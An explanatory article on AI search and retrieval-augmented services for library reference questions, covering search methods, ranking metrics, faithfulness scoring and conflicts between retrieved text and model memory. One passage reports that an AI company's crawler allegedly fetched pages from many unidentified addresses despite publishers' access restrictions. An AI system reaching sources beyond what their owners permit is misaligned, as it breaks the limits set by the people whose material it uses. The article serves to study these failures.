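# AI services that search databases: accuracy, misinformation and fairness in reference work

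## Reference questions and AI services that look things up

In reference work, librarians help people who come to a desk, send an email or open a chat window with a question. The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), part of the American Library Association, maintains the official American definition. Its current *Definition of Reference* (2021) describes the work as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need." This excludes workshops and formal teaching, which anticipate a need before anyone has asked. The 2008 version, which the journal article *What's in a Name?* reproduces, began with the individual transaction, in which library staff find, evaluate and interpret sources for another person.

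A reference librarian starts with the reference interview, a conversation to find out what the person needs. According to the draft of RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), the librarian lets the person state the question in full, rephrases it to check the meaning, and asks where they have already looked and whether they need current or historical information. The librarian then searches, which includes checking the original question for misspellings and factual errors. The librarian also explains the choice of sources, asks whether the answer meets the need, and can offer a written summary of what the search found. RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, which the association approved in September 2025, list chatbots and AI tools alongside the traditional desk as ways to deliver reference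 service.

Take a plain factual question: "What was the population of this city in 1963?" It resembles one of the three test emails that Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, based on real library enquiries. The question is harder than it looks. The United States takes its census in years ending in zero, so there is no census count for 1963. Suppose the census found 40,000 people in the city in 1960 and 50,000 in 1970 (both numbers are invented). If the city grew by the same number of people every year, the estimate for 1963 is

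40,000 + (3 ÷ 10) × (50,000 − 40,000) = 43,000.

A careful librarian would first ask whether the person means the city proper or the wider urban area. They would then give 43,000 as an estimate, state that it assumes steady growth, and point to the two census tables. If the city absorbed a large suburb in 1965, for example, much of the decade's growth came after 1963 and the estimate is too high.

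### Language models, retrieval and tool calls

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training it on a very large amount of writing adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. The parameters also come to encode many facts. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its training, without looking anything up.

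Parametric knowledge goes out of date because the training text has an end date. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models as "frozen snapshots of world knowledge". *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o was given the trending search "ricky hatton cause of death" and reported that the boxer was alive, although he had just died and the model had the option of searching the web.

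AI models can also get old, settled facts wrong. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to flaws in the training text and partly to the method itself, since a model generates likely text, which need not be true. A model answering from memory may get the 1963 population of a small city wrong, for example, because few documents in the training text will mention it and a plausible five-digit number is easy to generate.

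*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means fetching documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model to answer from. Before anyone asks a question, the system's operator cuts a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the system turns it into one or more search queries, pulls candidate passages from the index, ranks them, and adds the best few to the model's input along with the question. The model then generates an answer from that input, ideally with a citation for each claim. None of this changes the model's parameters, so a RAG system can answer from a table published this morning using a model whose training ended a year ago.

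The simplest RAG systems run a search for every question, whether or not it needs one. A more flexible method is the *tool call*, a structured request from the model to run an outside program, such as a database search. The model generates a short piece of text in a fixed format, with the name of the tool and the search terms. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then answers or makes another call.

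Letting an AI service decide when to search saves time and money, but it risks missing recent information. Kirsten and colleagues asked five search-based systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. GPT-4o with optional search got every one right without searching, while the other systems searched almost every time for facts they hardly needed to look up. On trending topics, however, GPT-4o with optional search covered 51% of the concepts that the researchers looked for, compared with 72% for a version of GPT-4o that always searched. Those models are now old, but developers still face the same design choice. A service that fails to search when it should will give an out-of-date answer as confidently as a current one.

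Retrieval also doesn't erase what the model learned in training, so the retrieved text can contradict it. If the model learned a figure of 52,000 for the city and the retrieved table gives 40,000, the model may use the less accurate number. Zhou and colleagues list such conflicts among the main difficulties of RAG, along with outdated or irrelevant retrieved pages.

### Four kinds of service

Most people meet these techniques in a *chatbot with web search*, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The user types a question in ordinary language, gets a written answer, often with links, and can ask a follow-up. Some chatbots search every time and others only when the model calls the search tool, so the number of sources varies widely. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, the median answer from GPT-4o with optional search contained no links.

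A *summary above search results* reaches people who may not have asked for one. In the best-known example, Google's AI Overviews, an ordinary search returns a written answer with its own sources above the usual list of links. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared results for 14,212 queries and found overviews on a substantial share of real users' searches. Google puts their audience at over 2.5 billion people a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* (May 2026). That total presumably includes some reluctant users, and the PC Gamer writer uses a browser extension to hide the summaries.

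Search summaries and chatbots are becoming less distinct. Google also offers AI Mode, a separate AI feature within Search, and in July its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), described the two products as a single search experience in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The distinction still matters for evidence about accuracy, because testing one product does not test the other, even when both come from the same company.

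A *library research assistant* is a language-model tool built into a library's catalogue or a scholarly database. It differs from the others mainly in that it searches material selected by the library and the database's makers, rather than the open web, where anyone can post. This selection excludes many bad sources, but it can also exclude the right one. For example, a database of journal articles may have nothing on the size of a small city in 1963.

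The last kind is the *agent*, which searches many times before it writes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe agents in terms of three actions: a search returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts; a fetch returns the text of one page; and a stop ends the process. The agent repeats searches and fetches, using each result to shape the next query. Yu and colleagues use "deep search" for agents that look for a particular fact and "deep research" for those that combine many sources into a long report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) distinguishes such agents from ordinary search-based models by the length of their output, which is a full report with citations rather than an answer of a paragraph or less.

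An agent of this kind is unnecessary for the population question unless the census tables are hard to find. It suits a question such as why the city grew as it did between the wars. Its longer process creates more opportunities for error. Yu and colleagues list simple technical faults, such as dead links and sites that block automated readers, and failures of judgement, such as relying on short extracts without opening the page or stopping before the agent has enough evidence. Another fault on their list directly affects reference work. When the sources leave a gap, an agent writing a report may fill it with what its model learned in training, and the reader cannot tell which parts came from the sources.

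### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone puts the 1963 question to a chatbot with web search and names the city. The model generates a tool call that searches for the city's name, "population", "census", 1960 and 1970. The search engine returns a ranked list of pages with short extracts. A second call fetches the page with the census table, and the surrounding software adds the table's text to the model's input, which now contains both the question and the two counts. The model works out the estimate from these, either in its own text or by calling a calculator. It then writes that there was no census in 1963, that the city had 40,000 people in 1960 and 50,000 in 1970, and that steady growth between the two gives about 43,000. It links to the table after the two counts, so the person can check them against the source and then check the arithmetic.

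There are two ways to judge that answer. *Factual accuracy* is whether a statement is true. *Faithfulness* is whether the documents the model received support the statement, true or not. Most statements have both qualities or neither, and the interesting cases are those that have only one.

If the retrieved page misprints the 1960 count as 46,000, a model that copies the number and does the same sum will report about 47,200 for 1963. That answer is faithful, because every step follows from the document, but it is wrong. If the search instead finds only a page on the city's architecture, with no population figures, the model might still write 43,000, from memory or by a lucky guess. That answer is accurate but unfaithful. The person who asked has the right number but can't confirm it from the source, and answering without a source will produce a wrong number for the next city.

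The example also shows that measuring faithfulness takes some judgement. The number 43,000 appears nowhere in the census table, so a checker that only looks for it there will mark a good answer as unsupported. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the more usual test, in which researchers check whether each claim follows from the retrieved text and turn the results into a score. The answer "about 43,000, if growth was steady" passes that test, but a flat statement that 43,000 people lived in the city in 1963 does not, because the two counts support that figure only if growth was steady. Accuracy is also hard to measure here, because without a 1963 count a checker can only compare the answer with the best available estimate.

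*Citation support* is narrower than faithfulness. It means that the cited source contains what the citing sentence attributes to it. An answer can draw correctly on the census table but link to the city's tourism page, so that the retrieved documents support the claim but the cited page does not. A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work that does not exist, such as a "Special City Census, 1963" with a convincing report number.

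Two more faults start earlier, in the search or in the question. *Source divergence* means answering from a document that is on the right topic but differs in its details from what the question needs, such as a table for the county when the question was about the city. A *false premise* is a factual error in the question itself. Someone who asks what the 1963 census found has assumed a census that never took place, and a good answer has to correct that assumption before giving a number. Librarians use the reference interview to catch false premises and to clear up ambiguity. In the test of capitals by Kirsten and colleagues, the only mistake came from Google's AI Overviews, which gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. The question meant the country, which a librarian could have found out by asking.

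### False information and fair treatment

*Misinformation* is false information, whatever the motives of the people who pass it on. *Disinformation* is false information that someone spreads to deceive. The misprinted census table is misinformation. If a property developer had forged the table to exaggerate the city's growth, it would also be disinformation. A chatbot that repeated the figure would give its user the same wrong answer in either case. *Planted content* is pages or documents that someone publishes so that search systems will find them and repeat their claims.

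*Group fairness* means that groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of different languages, get equal treatment or equally good results on average. *Individual fairness* means that similar people get similar treatment. A service can treat people differently only if it has an *identity cue*, which is a name, dialect, language or stated role from which it could infer who is asking. In the emails that Wang and colleagues wrote, the cues were the sender's name and a line stating the sender's role, such as undergraduate or faculty member.

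The words "on average" are needed because these systems can give different replies to the same question. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that called for yes, no or neither, up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes. So if one person gets the 43,000 estimate with both census tables and another gets only a number, the difference may be due to chance alone. Researchers need many replies to each group to tell whether a difference between groups is real.

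Individual fairness raises the different problem of deciding what should count as similar. Wang and colleagues accept that a library service may adapt its tone or level of detail to a person's role, and they look for differences that such needs don't explain. A professor might get a note on how the census drew the city boundary, and a first-year student might get the arithmetic spelled out, but it would be hard to defend giving only one of them the source.

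## How the search stage decides what the model reads

Before its model can answer, a search-based service has to decide whether to search, what to search for, which documents match, how to rank them and which ones to pass on. Any of these decisions can exclude a relevant source, such as a census table, and the model then has to answer without it.

### Whether to search, and for what

When searching is optional, either the model or a separate classifier decides whether to search. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two ways for a model to decide. The software can trigger a search when the model's confidence in its draft is low, or developers can train the model to produce a special marker whenever it needs evidence.

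Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared a model that decided for itself with a classifier that matched each new question against stored examples. The model did slightly better on finance and English grammar, where it is fairly obvious which questions belong to the database. On general factual claims, it searched for only 49% of those that needed checking, against 84% for the classifier. (The paper blames excessive searching, but a system that always searches gets 100% on this measure, so the low figure has to mean skipped searches.)

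Searching can also do harm when a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because they concerned the future, contained a false premise or left out something essential. One of these was "What is the capital of Georgia?", which Google's AI Overviews had mishandled. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of replies that correctly withheld a definite answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

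Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. One explanation is that people rarely write down that something is unknown. The models declined to answer about nine times in ten when all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, but less than one time in five when all of them seemed to support an answer.

If the service does search, it needs good search terms. Someone may ask how many people lived in a city in 1963, when the table they need is titled "Population of incorporated places, 1960". The model can add synonyms or split the question into two lookups, one for 1960 and one for 1970. It can also make up an answer, which the user never sees, and search for text that resembles it. This method, known as HyDE, can work because a made-up sentence about the city's population looks more like the target document than the question does.

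Ferrazzi and colleagues tested rewriting on four collections and scored the search results out of 100, with higher scores when relevant documents appeared nearer the top. The original questions averaged 50.3. Always using HyDE raised the average to 52.8, and letting the model decide whether and how to rewrite raised it to 55.6. But on the finance questions, both methods did slightly worse than the original wording.

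Searching with extra versions of a query can also bring in less relevant passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions. One method generated three alternative phrasings of each question and favoured passages that several of them had found. The passages it retrieved scored 0.67 out of 1 for relevance, compared with 0.81 for a single search with the original question.

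### Keyword search and embeddings

*Keyword search* looks for the words of the query in each passage. Its standard formula, BM25, dates from 1994. For a query q and a passage d, it adds up the following quantity for every word t in the query:

IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A)]

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, and A is the average passage length in the collection. The setting k₁ is usually between 1.2 and 2.0, and b is usually 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) is the logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more.

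Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 100,000 contain "population" and 100 contain the city's name. With base-10 logarithms, the IDF is 1 for "population" and 4 for the name. The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and lowers the scores of long passages, because they contain more words. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence of "population" scores 1 and ten occurrences score only 1.96. One mention of the city's name scores 4, so a passage that mentions the city once outranks one that only repeats "population".

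Keyword search fails when the document uses different words. A table headed "Inhabitants" gets no credit for a query about "population". *Embedding search* deals with this by comparing meanings. A neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Bal and Puhan's embeddings had 1,536 numbers each. The system makes an embedding of the query as well, and usually compares the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

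similarity(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the lists and adds the results. |q| is the length of q drawn as an arrow. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

Embedding search matches "inhabitants" with "population" well, but it may also match a city with the county around it, or 1963 with 1993, because texts about them are alike in most respects. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system for questions about AI policy, where embedding search returned a West Virginia bill for a question about Virginia.

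Many systems run both keyword and embedding searches and merge the rankings, since keywords are good at matching exact names and numbers and embeddings are good at matching paraphrases. Merging doesn't always improve the results, however. In Bal and Puhan's test, the combination scored 0.82 for relevance and embeddings alone scored 0.81, a difference well within the margin of error.

### What a structured database adds

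Library catalogues and statistical databases store information in labelled fields, such as place, year and author. A searcher can ask for exact values and join the conditions with AND, OR and NOT, which makes a *Boolean query*:

place = "the city" AND place type = "city" AND (year = 1960 OR year = 1970)

This query excludes the county table and the 1990 census, while a ranked search can only place them lower. *Subject headings* help with synonyms. Cataloguers choose them from a fixed list, so works that use "population", "inhabitants" or "residents" in their titles can all appear under one heading. However, a model has to use the catalogue's own heading, and a search for a plausible heading it made up may return nothing.

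Mathur and colleagues describe a failure that a search using fields could have prevented. For a question about AI policy work by organisations "other than" major governmental bodies, the top three passages all came from a US presidential order. The embedding search had matched the topic but did not apply the exclusion. A NOT condition on the issuing-authority field would have removed the order.

If a system cuts a table into ordinary text passages, it can lose the connection between a number and its row and column. Van Duijn and colleagues describe systems that instead have the model write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and run it on the intact table. For the population question, such a query would return 40,000 and 50,000 with their years attached. But a query that requires an exact year will miss a record if someone entered its year incorrectly.

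### Reranking and choosing passages

Embedding search is fast because the system prepares the passages' embeddings before it receives the question. *Reranking* uses a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, which lets it judge the match more closely. Running this model on a whole collection would take too long, so systems apply it only to the best candidates from the first search.

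Bal and Puhan's reranker, which cut 30 candidate passages to ten, had the best relevance score of the five methods, 0.85 against 0.81 for plain embedding search. But the score for coverage of the needed information fell from 0.89 to 0.85, and the margins of error overlap on both measures. Faithfulness was 0.89 or 0.90 for all five methods. This is unsurprising, since the model was told to use only the retrieved passages, and it can do that whether they contain a county table or a city table. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the answers.

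The system then decides how many passages to give the model. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest reranking about a hundred, removing duplicates and favouring recent sources, then passing on six to twelve. Favouring recent sources helps with a question about today's population but could easily lead to a wrong answer about the population in 1963.

What the model reads also depends on how the system split its documents into passages. If it split a table below the heading row, the model may receive numbers without years. The same paper recommends overlapping passages that preserve headings and tables. A chatbot that searches the web must also choose which pages to open. If the extract from the census page doesn't show the figures, the model may open a tourism page instead.

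### Measuring a search

Suppose a search for the 1963 population returns these five documents, in this order:

1. The county's population table for 1960 and 1970
2. The city's 1960 census table
3. A tourism page
4. A 1971 newspaper report of the city's 1970 count
5. An article on the city's architecture

Documents 2 and 4 are relevant. Suppose the search missed a third relevant document in the collection, a state handbook with both counts. *Recall at k* is the share of the collection's relevant documents that appear in the first k results. Here recall at 5 is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, and recall at 1 is zero.

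The *reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, so if that document is second, the reciprocal rank is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average reciprocal rank over a set of questions. Wang and colleagues wrote an email asking for a city's population in both 1963 and 1993. If a separate search for 1993 puts a relevant table first, its reciprocal rank is 1, and the mean for the two searches is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

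MRR depends only on the rank of the first relevant document. The 1963 search would still score 0.5 if the newspaper report were missing, although the model could not make the estimate without the report's 1970 count. Recall at 5 would fall if the report were missing, but it ignores order, so it does not show that the county table is at the top.

### Near misses

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how often commercial services fail at this stage. In February 2026 they gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots got most of them right, and the researchers sorted the 1,497 errors by cause:

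| Error | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found too little relevant material, or none |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The search found a source on the right topic with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but gave a malformed answer |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model put its own reasoning or prior beliefs above the evidence |
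| Wrong entity | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Misreading | 3.3% | The model had the right source and misread it |
| Wrong time | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Lost qualifier | 1.5% | The model dropped a word such as "proposed" |

Retrieval failure and source divergence together make up 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right source is rare. The exact split is less certain, because the three language models that sorted the errors agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of cases. The errors in the first two rows cannot all be attributed to the search engine, because the chatbot's model helps to write the queries and choose the sources.

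Retrieval failures were most common for local details, such as incidents in villages and local government business. A small city's population in 1963 is a similar kind of fact, because few pages mention it and many contain similar information.

Source divergence took three forms. In one, *cross-lingual substitution*, the search finds a source in another language that gives different details. A BBC Hindi article said that 7% of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, but the chatbot answered with the 10–12% figure from English-language maritime reports.

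*Scope mismatch* means that the source covers the right topic but the wrong level, period or group. Suzgun and colleagues cite a figure for crude oil imports used instead of one for total imports, and a count of male cricket participants used instead of the total for men and women. The county table in the population example would cause the same error.

The third form, *quote-attribution displacement*, occurs when a user asks what a particular speaker said and the search misses the article containing the quotation. The model then answers from general knowledge of the subject, so it may describe the subject correctly but get the speaker's claim wrong.

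Some of these errors are open to dispute because the researchers took the correct answers from BBC articles. One question was about the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*. Grok 4 averaged the season figures on Wikipedia, got 4.95 million and chose "five million". The BBC had reported about six million, so the answer counted as wrong. Suzgun and colleagues say that such cases have a limited but not negligible effect on accuracy. A librarian could have given both figures and their sources, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

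### Sources that a search cannot reach

Sometimes a good source exists but the service can't use it. Paywalls limit the full text to subscribers. A publisher may license its articles to one AI company and refuse others. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs may collect their pages, although a program can technically ignore it.

The BBC restricts AI companies' access in its robots.txt file and has threatened legal action against the AI search company Perplexity. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on questions that all came from the BBC and counted how often each one cited it. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Google's Gemini models often gave redirect links that hid the final address, so the researchers could not trace their sources in the same detail.

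The researchers suggest that Grok's figure may be higher because its developer, xAI, takes a looser view of crawling rules. They cite a report by the security company DataDome that one Grok request for a page set off 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok. They also cite an analysis in which the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found no BBC material in ChatGPT's answers about UK news. Citation counts alone can't show how much of the gap comes from legal compliance and how much from search quality.

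Claude and GPT-5 still answered at least 85% of the questions correctly, so other outlets usually carried the same facts. The harm is probably greater for local history, where a single newspaper may have the only account. Even when the answer is right, the user gets a link to a secondary source and has to work harder to find the original report.

### Better retrieval without better answers

Even if the search stage causes most errors, improving it may not improve the answers. Mathur and colleagues tested this on 947 AI policy documents. They retrained an embedding search system on policy questions and connected it to Mistral-7B, a small language model. The best retrained version raised mean reciprocal rank (MRR), a measure of how high the first relevant result appears, from 0.642 to 0.748. But on 300 questions, answer accuracy was 0.605 with the original search, 0.580 with a retrained version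 and 0.581 with no search.

The difference between 0.605 and 0.580 is small enough to be chance, but it certainly shows no gain. The choice of measure may partly explain this. The system gave the model the top 20 passages, so recall at 20 mattered more than the position of the first relevant one. Recall at 20 fell from 0.585 to between 0.48 and 0.51 in the three retrained versions, which placed a relevant passage closer to the top but found fewer relevant passages overall. The size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers labelled only passages that the original system had found, which gave that system an advantage.

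The two tests also used different questions. The researchers measured retrieval on 50 questions that a language model generated from the collection's documents and labels. The 300 questions for testing answers came from expert commentary, and some needed documents that the collection lacked. For a question about which section of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 provided for AI research institutes, the search returned the acts of earlier years, and the model sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law. For another question, about South Korea's public sector, the search found documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the model wrote about them as if they described South Korea.

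Better ranking can't supply a missing document, and it can make things worse by finding a more convincing substitute. Mathur and colleagues report that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident false answers. They used a small model, which limits how far their result applies, since a more capable one might have detected that the documents came from the wrong countries. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 on the same questions without searching.

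### Searching again

An agent can search again if its first search returns poor results, such as a table for the county when the question is about the city. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends agents for questions that are ambiguous or need several steps. For simple lookups, it recommends a fixed pipeline, which searches only once.

Agents that can search again don't always use that ability well. In the tests by Ferrazzi and colleagues, the agent searched again only 10% of the time, and when it did, on average 53% of the documents it retrieved were the same as before. Its ranking score on two collections was 43.9, below both a single plain search (45.5) and a fixed pipeline with rewriting and a reranker (49.5). The agent had no reranker, though, and a service could easily add one.

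Repeated searching is also slow and expensive. Ferrazzi and colleagues left their two largest collections out of that comparison because the agent would have taken more than seven days on each. Speed also depends on how an agent gets its information. In the web-shop tasks of *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), agents that browsed ordinary web pages took about 281 seconds per task, compared with 54 seconds for agents that used a prepared index or a structured interface.

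Extra searches keep adding to the cost after accuracy has stopped improving. Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times per question. Accuracy rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off. With more searches, the model also became steadily worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions. The deep research system in their comparison, a version of o4-mini, had the highest accuracy but cost over 221 times as much per correct response as GPT-4o-mini without search. These are old models and prices have fallen, so the ratio may be different now.

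Extra searches do the most harm when there is nothing to find. An agent looking for the results of a 1963 population census will keep finding pages about other years, any of which could supply a plausible number. Xie and colleagues tested several remedies on six models. Telling the models that they could decline to answer, showing them examples or having them first judge whether a question was answerable raised the rate at which they correctly declined from 50% to between 60% and 63%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points. Adding documents that described questions as unanswerable to the collection raised the rate by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked those documents too low for the models to see.

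## How the model turns retrieved text into an answer

After the search, ordinary software copies the chosen passages into the model's prompt, the full text that the model receives before it writes anything. Bal and Puhan print their prompt, which begins with instructions to answer only from the documents provided, cite them by number, and give a set reply if the evidence is insufficient. The retrieved passages come next, followed by the question.

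The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the whole prompt and the answer so far. If the prompt includes a census table that gives a city's 1960 population as 40,000, the model becomes much more likely to continue "In 1960 the city had" with "40,000". It can still write a different number, because its training also affects the probabilities.

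Components called attention heads carry information from earlier text to the next token. Some heads mostly bring in information from the prompt, and others mostly bring in what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work in which heads swapped roles after a slight change in how much the prompt conflicted with what the model had learned, which makes it hard to switch off only the second kind.

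A model can even copy the start of a phrase from a document and complete it from memory. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, traced which document their system relied on as it wrote about Ernest Hemingway. For the word "Sun", it relied heavily on a document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. For the rest of the title, it relied on no document more than another. The same language model also completed the title when given only the opening words and no documents. Completing a title from memory is harmless with a famous novel, but doing so with a partly copied report title could produce a fabricated reference.

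### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues gave retrieval-augmented generation its name, and their version had an explicit formula. Let x be the question, y an answer and z a retrieved document. Then

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the few documents that the search ranked highest. The first factor, p(z | x), is the weight that the search gives to a document, calculated from the similarity of its embedding to the question's. The second, p(y | x, z), is the probability that the model writes the answer y after reading the question and that one document.

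Suppose someone asks for the city's population in 1960, and the search returns three documents (all the numbers are invented):

| Document | Weight from the search | Chance of "40,000" | Chance of "90,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| City census table | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| County census table | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Tourism page | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The probability of the right answer is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.49. The probability of the county's figure, 90,000, is 0.38. If the search had given the county table a weight of 0.5 and the city table 0.4, the county's figure would have been more probable than the right answer, 0.47 to 0.41, even though the model's probabilities for each document were unchanged.

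In this version, one document has to account for the whole answer. A second version applies the sum to each token separately, so different documents can supply different parts of a sentence.

Current services generally drop the sum and put all the passages into one prompt, as Bal and Puhan did, so the model calculates p(y | x, z₁, z₂, …, zₖ) directly. This suits the 1963 question, because the estimate needs the counts for 1960 and 1970, which may be in different documents. But it also drops the search's weights, so unless the software adds them to the prompt, the model gets no numbers showing that the first passage was a close match and the tenth a poor one. Lewis and colleagues also trained part of the search system together with the language model, whereas a service today can connect an already trained model to a separate search engine.

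### The faithfulness score

To measure how closely an answer keeps to its documents, researchers usually split it into separate claims and calculate

faithfulness = claims that the documents support ÷ all claims in the answer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, use this definition.

Suppose the retrieved table gives 40,000 for 1960 and 50,000 for 1970, with a note that both counts cover the area within the city limits. The chatbot's answer makes four claims:

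1. The city had 40,000 people in 1963.
2. It had 50,000 in 1970.
3. That was 10,000 more than at the earlier count.
4. Both counts cover the area within the city limits.

The table supports the last three claims but not the first, because the 40,000 figure is for 1960. The score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, even though the unsupported claim is the only one the person asked about. If the chatbot added four more correct details from the table, the score would rise to 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 without the answer becoming any more accurate on that question.

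Some software instead rejects only the claims that the documents contradict. The table has no figure for 1963, so such software could pass all four claims and give a perfect score.

In their biomedical study, Bal and Puhan also ran their system without documents as a comparison. It scored 0.978 for faithfulness, while the five versions with documents scored roughly 0.90. The researchers call the higher score an artefact because their evaluation software, DeepEval, counted the absence of contradictions, and there were no documents to contradict. Under the formula above, the same answers would have scored zero. For relevance to the question, the system without documents scored 0.287, against 0.658 to 0.701 for the others.

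The artefact also makes the scores of the versions with documents less reliable. If the software accepts any claim that the passages don't contradict, a model can add facts from its training without lowering its score.

Even under the stricter formula, a model earns credit for repeating a false document. In one part of their study, Yang and colleagues gave models a mixture of accurate evidence and plausible misinformation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.9% for faithfulness but answered only 38.6% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 scored lower for faithfulness, at 83.2%, but answered 61.5% correctly.

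### When the model overrides its source

A model can have the right passage in its prompt and still answer from something else. Such overrides made up 8.2% of the chatbot errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, but 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. In some cases the chatbot replaced a figure in the article with a more standard one. For example, a BBC article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles (about 4,023 km), while the usual official figure is 4,096 km. An answer of 4,096 km counted as an error, though many readers would prefer it.

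A model's training knowledge can be useful. In one test, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy from documents would have answered none of them. The difficulty is deciding when the retrieved text should override what the model learned in training.

Early research suggested that models made too little use of their documents. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and tested whether models followed the altered text. The models relied too much on memorised answers. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), they ignored the passage in about 47% of cases.

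Other early experiments suggested the opposite. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) gave models many retrieved passages at once and found that they seldom fell back on memorised answers. They warned that this might not hold with poorer retrieval or with models that had learned more facts. A team led by Jian Xie suspected that swapping names had produced clumsy passages, so they had a language model write fluent false ones. According to Jeripity Venkata, models followed these passages about 96% of the time. But *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) recounts that models tended to keep their original answer when the prompt also held a passage that agreed with their training.

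These results are compatible if the quality of the passage matters and if supporting evidence makes a model more likely to keep to what it learned. Neither condition does much to protect a search service, because most false web pages are fluent and the search may not find a page that supports the model's original answer.

### When the model follows a wrong source

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both kinds of mistake. The researchers took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and dates, and changed the answer in the accompanying document by different amounts. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both switched to the correct answer about 90% of the time. A model that always adopted the document's answer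 would do even better on the second test, so the first test is needed to identify such a model.

Models were more likely to repeat a document's error when it was small than when it was large. In one question, the original document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document was changed to 45 mg, but 20 mg when the document was changed to 300 mg. A census figure of 40,000 misprinted as 46,000 is therefore more likely to mislead a model than one misprinted as 400,000. Models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when they had given their own answer a low probability.

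Newer models can defer even more to the text they are given. Jeripity Venkata placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, most of them about creative works, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the contradiction came in a second message, after each model had given its own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models followed it less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones.

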